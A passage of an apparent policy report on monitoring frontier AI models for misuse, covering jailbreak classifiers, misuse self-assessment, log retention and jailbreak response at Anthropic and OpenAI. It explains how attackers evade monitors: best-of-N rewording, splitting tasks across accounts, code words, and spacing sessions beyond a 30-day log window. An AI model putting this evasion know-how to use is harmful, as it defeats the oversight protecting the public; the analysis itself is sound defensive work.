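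Anthropic reports that, of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the model without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The often-quoted 95% figure is the approximate share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifiers stopped. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

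In a harder test, human attackers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on an early version of the system without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused far too many harmless requests for normal use. During a public challenge against a more practical version, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

Its successor fixed some of the weaknesses these attacks had exposed. The original output classifier checked answers without the question, so it could miss an answer that used innocent code words for dangerous chemicals. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) checks the question and answer together. To save computing power, a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The design also uses probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity directly and need very little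 computing power. Together these changes cut computing use to one-fortieth of what running the new question-and-answer classifier on all traffic would require, and the system refused only 0.05% of production traffic.

Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours attacking this system, and no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak had become hard to find. But an attack that got full answers to five of the eight questions would still count as a failure, even though those five might be all a weapon-maker needed.

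Later results also suggest that human red-teamers miss a lot. Anthropic tested its automated red-teaming system on three generations of its production classifiers, and the system outperformed the best bounty entries in nearly every comparison. According to Anthropic, it needed 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties. A bounty that turns up no weaknesses is therefore weaker evidence than before that a classifier is safe. An attacker with a comparable system could search just as fast.

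*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, describes a less compute-intensive way to find misuse after the fact. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a human should look, with a one-sentence explanation. Because the conversation is already in the model's working memory, this adds only a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

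These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they cannot reveal misuse that both systems missed. A user whose misleading conversation got the model to help may also get a favourable assessment from it, since the model reads the same conversation when making the assessment. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

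These figures apply only to traffic that the classifiers screen. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web puts the gap at eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and the traffic at about 133 million exchanges involving some 50,000 people. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers, so the gap was less dangerous than the same failure in a public product would have been. But it happened at a company that had published more about its classifiers than most, and red-teaming the classifiers themselves would not have revealed it. A claim about monitoring therefore needs to include both a measure of how well the monitor works and the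 share of traffic it covers.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. Both rates are close to the published results of the original Constitutional Classifiers. Each day the classifier would flag about 40,000 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 dangerous ones.

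Suppose a company's classifier screens 10 million conversations a day, 10 of which are dangerous, and flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones. It would catch 9 or 10 of the dangerous conversations but also flag about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 4,200 would be real. If each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need over 3,300 hours of review a day, or more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would see so few real cases that they might well dismiss one.

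The company could add a second, slower model that examines only the flagged conversations. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cut false positives by a factor of about 185. The same reduction here would leave about 216 false alarms a day. However, the second stage may also discard real cases by mistake. The table compares a second stage that keeps 90% of real cases with one that keeps only 40%.

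| Invented example | Real cases flagged per day | False alarms per day | Flags per real case | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9.5 | 40,000 | 4,200 | 3,300 |
| Second stage keeps 90% of real cases | 8.6 | 216 | 26 | 19 |
| Second stage keeps 40% of real cases | 3.8 | 216 | 58 | 18 |

With either version of the second stage, two or three reviewers can handle work that would otherwise take 400. The two versions would look much alike to the reviewers, because nobody sees the cases that the second stage discards. The bad version is plausible. Mowshowitz writes that the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring lost most of the true positives in two cases. A company can find out which version it has by planting known cases of misuse in the traffic and counting how many reach a human.

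The example also shows why developers work to lower false-positive rates that already look tiny. At the 0.05% that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports, the first stage would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day, an eighth as many. When a classifier blocks answers instead of only flagging them, each false alarm also denies a customer a legitimate answer, and no later stage can undo that. This is a good reason to keep real-time blocking narrow and leave doubtful cases to slower checks, at least where a single answer can't do great harm. With a working recipe for a pathogen, catching the user an hour later may be too late.

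### Misuse spread over many accounts

Some misuse is spread over many conversations, none of which a classifier could reasonably block on its own. Breaking into a company's network involves dozens of tasks that honest people also do, such as listing the machines on a network, writing a login script or sorting a spreadsheet. Suppose an attacker spreads forty such tasks over eight accounts, and each task has a 2% probability of being misuse when judged alone. Flagging every conversation at that threshold would also flag an enormous number of harmless ones. But an investigator who can see that the eight accounts are linked and that every task concerns the same target may recognize the misuse easily.

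Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation on its own. Anthropic said the attackers had split the work into small, innocent-seeming tasks and pretended to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

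Criminal gangs and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tracks the people behind them as numbered "Generative Threat Groups", much as security firms track hacking groups. Each group may have many accounts and change them often. Anthropic also argues that AI adds more danger by speeding up every stage of an attack than by writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) at scale. If so, a classifier trained to recognise exploits will miss much of the dangerous help AI gives attackers.

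Investigators connect accounts by looking for shared features, such as payment details, network addresses, reused prompts or common targets. This takes far more work than reading one conversation, and it can mistake ordinary users for a coordinated group. Students on the same course, for example, may share a network, copy each other's prompts and practise on the same test server. Linking accounts also means that the company examines the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong, which intrudes on their privacy even when a machine does the reading.

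Anthropic explains in its Roadmap that blocking individual answers is not enough to stop coordinated misuse, because stopping it "can involve dedicated investigation of patterns across many users and interactions". It hopes to automate much of this work, with a goal of near-autonomous attack investigations by 1 January 2027.

Anthropic's goal for investigations addresses the right problem, since attackers can use AI to multiply their activity faster than a company can hire investigators. However, progress toward it is hard for outsiders to assess. For its red-teaming goal, Anthropic named a standard (the results of its own bug bounties) and reported how its system compared. It has published no equivalent for investigations, such as the share of known campaigns that the system should find or how often it may flag an innocent customer. Anthropic could use its own case files to check whether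 the system finds the campaigns that human investigators have already uncovered, though this wouldn't show how many campaigns remain undetected.

### Other companies' clouds and downloadable weights

Businesses can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as the developer's own service, and the cloud company may promise its customers not to share their prompts with anyone else. Real-time classifiers can still run alongside the model on these services, because they need only the current conversation. Asynchronous analysis and account investigations need stored records, so they work only if the cloud company keeps those records and either examines them itself or shares them. If a group uses several services, each has only part of the record of its activity, and there may be no company with enough of that record to recognise the pattern.

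Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered partners' platforms in a single criterion, which required the company to document how its models would meet every other ASL-3 deployment requirement even in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". This was the right principle, since an attacker will pick the weakest route to the model. But the documentation could only be as reliable as Anthropic's knowledge of what its partners did, and the company didn't have to publish what share of its cloud traffic anyone was monitoring.

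Outside testers raise a similar difficulty. In 2026, after incidents in environments run by other organisations, Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. These testers need versions without some of the classifiers that generally released models have, so Anthropic has to rely on their promises where it would normally rely on its own controls.

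A developer that publishes a model's weights may be unable to monitor the model's use at all. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, so their prompts never pass through the developer's servers. Users don't have to install the classifiers, which are separate programs, and the developer has no account to ban. Further training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse, often with modest effort. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic concedes that its red-teaming standard "may be difficult or impossible" to meet if a developer releases the weights or lets untrusted users retrain the model without supervision.

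Companies that host open-weight models can still monitor their own customers, but the developer's safety framework doesn't bind those companies. The developer can also watch public forums for signs of misuse, though it can't do much about what it finds because it can't recall the copies. Nearly all protection therefore has to come before release. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, one of the measures that OpenAI's framework suggests, and it should judge the model against its capability thresholds as though every removable safeguard were already gone. A framework can reasonably permit the release of a dangerous model as a hosted service because monitoring will catch misuse, but that reasoning makes very little sense for a model that people can download.

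### Monitoring inside the company

Developers also monitor their own staff and AI agents, who may use models that are more capable than any on sale and have fewer filters. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed automated review of internal Claude Code use and checks on proposed code changes, and the company has since widened its coverage. OpenAI expanded its system after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI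 said the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests of the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of real traffic. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by 18 November the company was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

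## Keeping logs

Investigators can search only what a developer has logged, so a promise to keep logs has to specify what they will include. Logs should include at least the prompt and the answer. For an AI agent that operates other software, the commands it ran may matter more than what it wrote. Investigators also need account details to link accounts that belong to the same user.

A company that promises to keep logs also needs to specify for how long. A 30-day period can be a minimum, which protects the public by stopping the company from discarding evidence early, or a deadline for deletion, which protects the customer. Anthropic now makes both promises about its most capable models, so 30 days is the minimum and the maximum for most conversations.

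The developer, a cloud provider or the customer can store the records, and whoever stores them usually controls who can read them. Logs kept for safety would also be useful for training models or fixing bugs, so a careful commitment specifies the permitted uses. It also needs exceptions to deletion, so that a conversation under investigation isn't deleted when the normal retention period ends, but exceptions that are too broad would let the company keep almost anything.

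### A promise that lapsed before it applied

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models "should be retained for at least 30 days" to help in an emergency. Customers could hold these records themselves where that made sense, for example in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic would also explore exceptions for low-risk uses where it could guarantee safety. The wording was firmer for internal use, including red-teaming and training runs, where Anthropic would log everything and keep the records for at least 30 days. The policy didn't specify who could read customers' records or when anyone had to delete them.

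These commitments applied only to ASL-3 models, and Anthropic had none in 2023. Version 2.0 replaced the policy in October 2024, seven months before the company first used its ASL-3 protections, so the 30-day promise never covered any model. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 included only "any necessary retention of logs", and only as an example of how Anthropic might meet its broader criteria. Anthropic decided what was necessary, and an outsider could not show that a given period was too short.

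In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of writing an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. Staff sent the report to the company's leadership on 29 March 2026. Anthropic then gave itself six weeks to publish a follow-up goal or announce that it would not set one. On 5 May, it announced that it would not. It was already working on a major project to improve retention for certain future models, and it thought its internal processes would keep that project moving without a public deadline.

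Dropping the goal did little harm, though it could have looked like a retreat at the time. A much stricter rule followed five weeks later. Outsiders still can't compare that rule with what the internal report recommended.

### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts and outputs of what it calls Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. The first were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six, including Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which the company added on 9 November.

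The rule affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. These businesses kept their ZDR contracts but couldn't use the new models under them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a business can switch on retention for one workspace, a separately configured part of its account, and use the new models there without changing its other workspaces. A request to Fable 5 from a workspace without retention returns an error message, which makes the rule unusually easy for outsiders with a ZDR account to test.

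Anthropic writes that it may designate a model as covered when the model crosses "capability thresholds", and mentions software engineering, agentic work, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity. These thresholds are separate from those in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's strictest rule on customer logs is therefore in its online help centre, and the company can change it without issuing a new version of its policy.

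Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that are visible only across many requests. Its examples are espionage campaigns, extortion campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a request, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

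These examples call for very different retention periods. An automated best-of-N attack may be over within an hour, so a day of logs would usually be enough to find it, while espionage can go on for months. Anthropic explains why it needs to see more than one request at a time, but not why it should keep logs for 30 days rather than ten or ninety.

No Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The original June text, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, was stricter. It allowed access only after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's written request, and it described review tools that prevented copying, exporting and downloading. The current text lists a flag for potential harm as one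 example of when staff may read conversations, and it omits the limits on copying.

Anthropic also widened the exception to deletion. In June, it could keep a conversation beyond the 30 days if the conversation was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. The current text replaces the first condition with any conversation that the automated systems have flagged, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years. *Covered Models* still has the narrower wording.

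This matters because most flags are false. In the example in the previous section, a classifier flagged 40,000 harmless conversations a day. If every flag led to two years of storage, the company would hold about 29 million harmless conversations at any time (40,000 × 730). Anthropic calls such cases rare, and a second stage of checking could cut the number sharply. But Anthropic could remove the problem by tying longer storage to an investigation opened by a person, as its June text did.

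Anthropic has other retention periods besides the 30-day rule. *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* covers one for business users of Anthropic's chat products. The table gives the main periods as of December 2026.

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Covered Models, standard terms | 30 days, longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
| Covered Models, customer-held storage | No copy after transfer to the customer |
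| Older models under ZDR | No storage after the answer |
| Flagged conversations | Up to two years |
| Batch jobs (large sets of requests processed together) | 29 days |
| Data from running code on Anthropic's servers | Up to 30 days |
| Enterprise chats | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a period |
| Activity records for customers' compliance teams | Six years |

Some records remain even under ZDR. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers its programming tool Claude Code, makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. ZDR does not cover some features. If a ZDR customer uploads a document through Anthropic's file service, Anthropic stores it until the customer deletes it or it expires, and usually does not block the upload to warn them.

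### How the length of the window affects detection

Suppose an attacker needs twelve sessions to plan a break-in and runs one every five days, from day 0 to day 55. Each session looks harmless, so no classifier flags it. A separate detector compares the stored sessions and raises an alarm when it finds eight that belong together.

With a 30-day window, the detector can never check more than seven sessions at once. On day 30 it can check the sessions from days 0 to 30, but by the time the eighth session arrives on day 35, the first has been deleted. The attacker finishes on day 55 without setting off the alarm, even though every session was in the logs for a month. With a 60-day window, the alarm sounds on day 35, with four sessions still to come. If nobody acted on the alarm, the logs would hold all twelve sessions by day 55.

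A detector that needs *n* sessions spaced *d* days apart needs a window of at least (*n* − 1) × *d* days. Here that is 7 × 5 = 35 days, so five more days would have been enough. A window of *W* days can hold at most *W*/*d* sessions, rounded down, plus one. The next table applies this to the same twelve sessions at three different speeds.

| Time between sessions | Most sessions visible in 30 days | In 60 days | In 90 days |
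|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 days | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 days | 4 | 7 | 10 |

An attacker who slows down to one session every ten days also escapes detection with a 60-day window. So a longer window can't guarantee detection, but it makes a careful attacker take longer. To keep fewer than eight sessions visible, this attacker has to spread the work over more than 47 days with a 30-day window and more than 94 days with a 60-day window. The delay helps if the target fixes the weakness in the meantime or the developer improves its detector. Since Anthropic publishes the length of its window, attackers can plan around it.

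The two-year exception for flagged conversations doesn't apply here, because no single session was flagged. A developer could instead delete the text after 30 days and, for longer, keep a short description of each session, like the one-sentence assessments in Zhang and colleagues' method. A detector could then count eight suspicious descriptions over several months. This would intrude less on privacy than keeping full conversations for longer. However, a description contains only what seemed relevant when the system wrote it, so investigators who later learn of a new kind of attack might find no trace of it in the descriptions.

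### The case against keeping conversations

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers mostly accepted the security argument for the rule but found it difficult in practice. Many work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. A lawyer who lets an outside company's reviewer read a client's file may be breaking a professional duty, even if the reviewer behaves well. A business that lets another company store its data may also have to notify all its customers and update their contracts.

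A second objection is that stored conversations can leak. An archive of a month's prompts from banks, law firms and hospitals would attract the same state-backed hackers that the logs are supposed to help detect. A breach would expose much less data if the developer stored nothing after answering each prompt.

Courts can also order a company to keep or hand over logs, and such an order overrides the company's own deletion policy. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until late September. The order didn't cover customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose conversations OpenAI had never stored. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations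 with identifying details removed.

The main reply is that these dangers stay small if logs are kept briefly and guarded well. Anthropic deletes most conversations after 30 days, says it never trains on business customers' data without permission, and lets eligible customers add their own encryption keys. These measures protect well against curious employees, less well against a skilled intruder, and not at all against a court.

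Another reply would be to exempt harmless uses, as the 2023 policy suggested. A hospital that summarises patient notes is very unlikely to be planning a cyberattack. The June rule has no such exemption and depends only on which model is used. One argument for this strictness is that Anthropic has seen criminals steal business customers' credentials. A thief with the hospital's login can ask the model for anything, and an exemption based on the hospital's stated use would hide the thief's requests too. This is a strong reason to monitor the hospital's account, but a much weaker reason for Anthropic, rather than someone else, to hold the patient notes.

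### Storage in the customer's own cloud

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which separates monitoring from storage. EFS partly returns to Anthropic's original idea, since the 2023 policy had already allowed customers to hold the records. More than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, helped design EFS.

1. The customer's staff or agents use the model, and the real-time classifiers check each request as usual.
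2. The prompts and outputs go into storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer encrypts them with its own keys and sets the rules for access. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
3. An automated system reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
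4. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. This has nothing to do with the safety cases that Google DeepMind prepares.
5. The customer's security staff receive the alert, look up the conversations in their own logs and decide what to do.

Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business can use just the ones it needs. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. Some Anthropic features stop working under EFS, including new batch jobs and hosted agents.

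It is less clear how long the customer has to keep the data. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* reports that customers store it "under their own retention policies". If a customer could choose ten days, the automated system would have only ten days of data to search, which would make the window problem worse. A customer that chose 90 days would give the system more data to search than Anthropic's own archive does, provided the rolling window is that long.

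Anthropic eased the June rule before EFS was ready. From September, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications, and Anthropic later extended this to Fable 5.2. Real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, but nobody stores the conversations that would reveal a pattern over time. Anthropic presents the arrangement as temporary and can withdraw it. How much it weakens detection depends on how many customers have it and how carefully Anthropic chose them.

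Customers could start using EFS in late November. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, described the launch the next day as a public beta, and Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported that the first customers had it. EFS covers Anthropic's own platform and the cloud services of Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's is still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.

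Covered Models still require 30-day retention, and an older ZDR contract still doesn't give access to them unless Anthropic expressly agrees. The headline of *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) therefore overstates the change, though the article is right that Anthropic backed down under pressure from customers. In August, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had already distinguished moving a compulsory copy from abolishing it. Anthropic calls the new arrangement a form of ZDR because Anthropic itself keeps nothing, but the customer now has an archive that didn't exist under its old contract, which a hacker can try to steal or a court can order the customer to hand over.

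### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a similar system two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was testing Private Safety Processing, which also checks for misuse across related interactions, with early customers. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted while the customer holds the keys. OpenAI planned a technical white paper and a wider release for September.

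The important difference is that OpenAI's system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, without the prompts or answers behind it, while Anthropic's sends the alert to the customer.

| | Anthropic's standard 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer or OpenAI |
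| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, if OpenAI stores the data |
| Can the developer's staff read flagged conversations? | Yes, through approved reviewers (on Anthropic's own platform) | No | No |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic (on its own platform) | The customer | OpenAI |

A signal without any text is hard to act on. Most alarms are false, and OpenAI can't read the conversation to check, so it has to ask the customer for an explanation or restrict the account of someone who may be innocent. But OpenAI still knows that an alarm went off. If one customer triggers thirty alarms in a month and calls every one a mistake, it can treat that pattern as evidence.

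### When only the customer sees the alert

Anthropic's approach works well if the customer is the victim. If a criminal steals a bank employee's login, the bank wants to know, and its staff can quickly check whether the employee was at work that night. They can also tell whether a suspicious network scan was a security test the bank had ordered. An outside reviewer would have to ask the bank for this information. The approach also works well if an agent breaks into an internal database on its own initiative, since the bank can shut it down and assess the damage.

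Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated firms now have to find staff to handle the alerts. Large banks have teams for this, but a smaller firm might leave alerts unread for weeks, and nobody at Anthropic would be looking at them either.

Misuse by insiders is a harder problem. If an engineer on a company's security team uses the company's access to Claude to write malicious software, the alert goes to that team, and he may be the person on duty. Even if a colleague sees it first, the company may prefer to dismiss him and tell nobody. Customers can reduce the first risk by sending a copy of each alert to a separate department, such as internal audit, but they have less reason to guard against their own reluctance to report.

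The system is weakest when the customer is the one responsible for the misuse. A criminal group's front company would receive a notice that the detector had flagged its activity, and could then change its methods or move to another provider. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, so much of the protection depends on how well it checks them beforehand. The risk is small for a large, regulated bank, but it would grow if Anthropic opened EFS to many smaller firms that it knows less about.

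Anthropic also loses information that could protect other customers. A group that has stolen logins from five companies might cause one minor alert at each. Each company would see little reason for concern, but someone who saw all five alerts might recognise a campaign. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the stored conversations to train classifiers. Customers will welcome this, but a new jailbreak in one company's logs can keep working everywhere else unless that company reports it.

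It is unclear how complete this loss is. Anthropic describes EFS as a form of ZDR, and its developer documentation allows it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR". This seems to conflict with Pogorelec's account, in which no copy remains after the transfer. A customer that cares about the answer would do well to have it written into its contract.

Anthropic could recover some of the information it loses without reading anyone's conversations. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so customers could agree to share each case's type and severity and whether they had confirmed it. Anthropic could then notice a cluster of cases across several companies, or a customer that never confirms any. This would bring EFS close to OpenAI's design while leaving the detailed review to people who know the business. For the most serious alerts, such as those about biological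 weapons, sharing this information seems a reasonable condition of access.

### Other frameworks and the law

Anthropic is unusual in having a public retention rule tied to its most capable models, though the rule is outside its safety framework. In the frameworks compared earlier, the only logs linked to a capability threshold are Anthropic's planned central records of its own AI development. OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks mention monitoring, which presumably requires storing some data, but neither company attaches a retention period to its thresholds, so readers of those frameworks can't tell how far back an investigator could search conversations.

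The law does require developers to keep some safety records, though mostly not logs. Under California's SB 53, a developer that redacts its published safety documents has to keep the unredacted information for five years. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. Neither duty requires a company to store ordinary conversations in case one later turns out to matter.

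Once the relevant provisions apply, the EU AI Act will require companies that supply or use systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. The duty depends on what the system is for, so a general chatbot isn't covered merely because its model is very capable. The rule could therefore apply to a model when it is used in a recruitment tool but not when someone asks it about network security.

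European data protection law, however, lets companies keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires, so a developer that wanted to keep logs for 60 days instead of 30 would have to show why 30 days was too short. The best evidence would be real campaigns that its detectors missed because the logs of the early sessions had already been deleted. Anthropic could look for these in the cases it has investigated, where it may hold flagged conversations going back two years.

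## Receiving and fixing reported jailbreaks

Developers hear about many jailbreaks from outsiders, such as bug bounty hunters, academics, government testers and other companies. The developer then has to confirm that the technique works, rate how dangerous it is, contain it, fix the weakness, test the fix, search old logs for earlier use and warn others who may have the same weakness. The published frameworks mention several of these steps but rarely set a time limit for any of them.

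### Receiving and confirming a report

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to maintain "a publicly available channel for privately reporting model vulnerabilities". Anyone can check that the channel exists, but the promise doesn't cover how often staff read the reports or how soon they reply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) partly addresses this omission. The company is creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock, and it has opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

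To confirm a report, engineers need to run the technique several times on the current version of the product, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They should also compare the answers with what the model would give without its safeguards. A jailbreak that gets past the filter may still produce an answer about a poison that is too vague to help anyone make it.

This step can also delay the later ones. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying temporary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It sets no limit on how long confirmation may take, so it could leave a report in a queue for ten days without breaking this commitment.

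### Rating the severity

After restoring Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers add up scores for four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many different attacks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily someone could get hold of it.

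Reviewers can set the rating above the total, for example if no fix will be available soon or if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, but they can't set it below. This is sensible because it stops a company under commercial pressure from reducing an inconvenient score afterwards, but the company can still score the four parts low to begin with.

If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, it is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

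The existing tools in this comparison include other companies' AI models. Anthropic deliberately excluded those when it defined its safety levels in 2023, to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each developer excuses its own risks by pointing to another's. The newer baseline makes sense for deciding which reported jailbreaks to fix first, since fixing one does little good if a free model gives the same help. But it is a poor reason to leave a jailbreak unfixed, because every careless release by a competitor would then lower the score.

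Another weakness is that a technique scores zero for ease of access if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even though someone else may have found it independently. Evidence of earlier use isn't among the listed reasons for raising a rating, although the list is open-ended. A company should therefore search its logs for earlier use before it settles the rating.

### Containing the jailbreak

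While engineers work on a lasting fix, the company can block the affected kind of answer, send those requests to a weaker model or suspend the accounts involved. SC Media quotes OpenAI saying it "may" do any of these when activity looks unsafe. On Fable 5, a blocked request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. Rerouting inconveniences honest users less than a refusal does, so a company can apply it quickly and broadly while still investigating.

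The last resort is to withdraw the model. Anthropic's first policy required it to document and test a way of restricting access in an extreme emergency. Version 2.2 kept this requirement for severe jailbreaks and added that Anthropic would "run exercises to ensure our readiness". Version 3.4 contains neither commitment, though Anthropic may have similar procedures in other documents. Losing the commitment to exercises matters because staff who have never practised a shutdown may not know who can order one in an emergency.

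### Fixing and retesting

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), engineers can often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers. A jailbreak that exposes a basic design flaw may need new defences, which take weeks to months.

The quick repair uses a technique from *Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples* (Peng et al., 2024). Engineers give a language model one or a few examples of a new jailbreak, have it write many variations, and train the classifier on those variations. In the original study, the best version of the method used one example of each attack strategy. It cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of related attacks not included in the examples by a factor of more than 15.

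Anthropic later tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It split the prompts by date, trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although putting it into production could add days.

This is encouraging evidence that one report can protect against many similar attacks. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier. Real attackers would notice that their technique had stopped working and try something else, which a test on stored prompts can't capture. The update also raised the false alarm rate on a set of hard biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one extra blocked question in every 28.

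Some jailbreaks need a slower repair than a patch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's standard detection. CAISI and AISI are the American and British government bodies that test advanced models. Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards because patching that one exploit would have left the underlying weakness in place.

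A retest should cover the reported prompt, new variations of it and a large sample of harmless requests. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, which makes the result more credible than one from internal testing alone. Neither Anthropic's policy nor its severity scale specifies how often an attack may still succeed once the company calls it fixed.

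### Searching old logs and warning others

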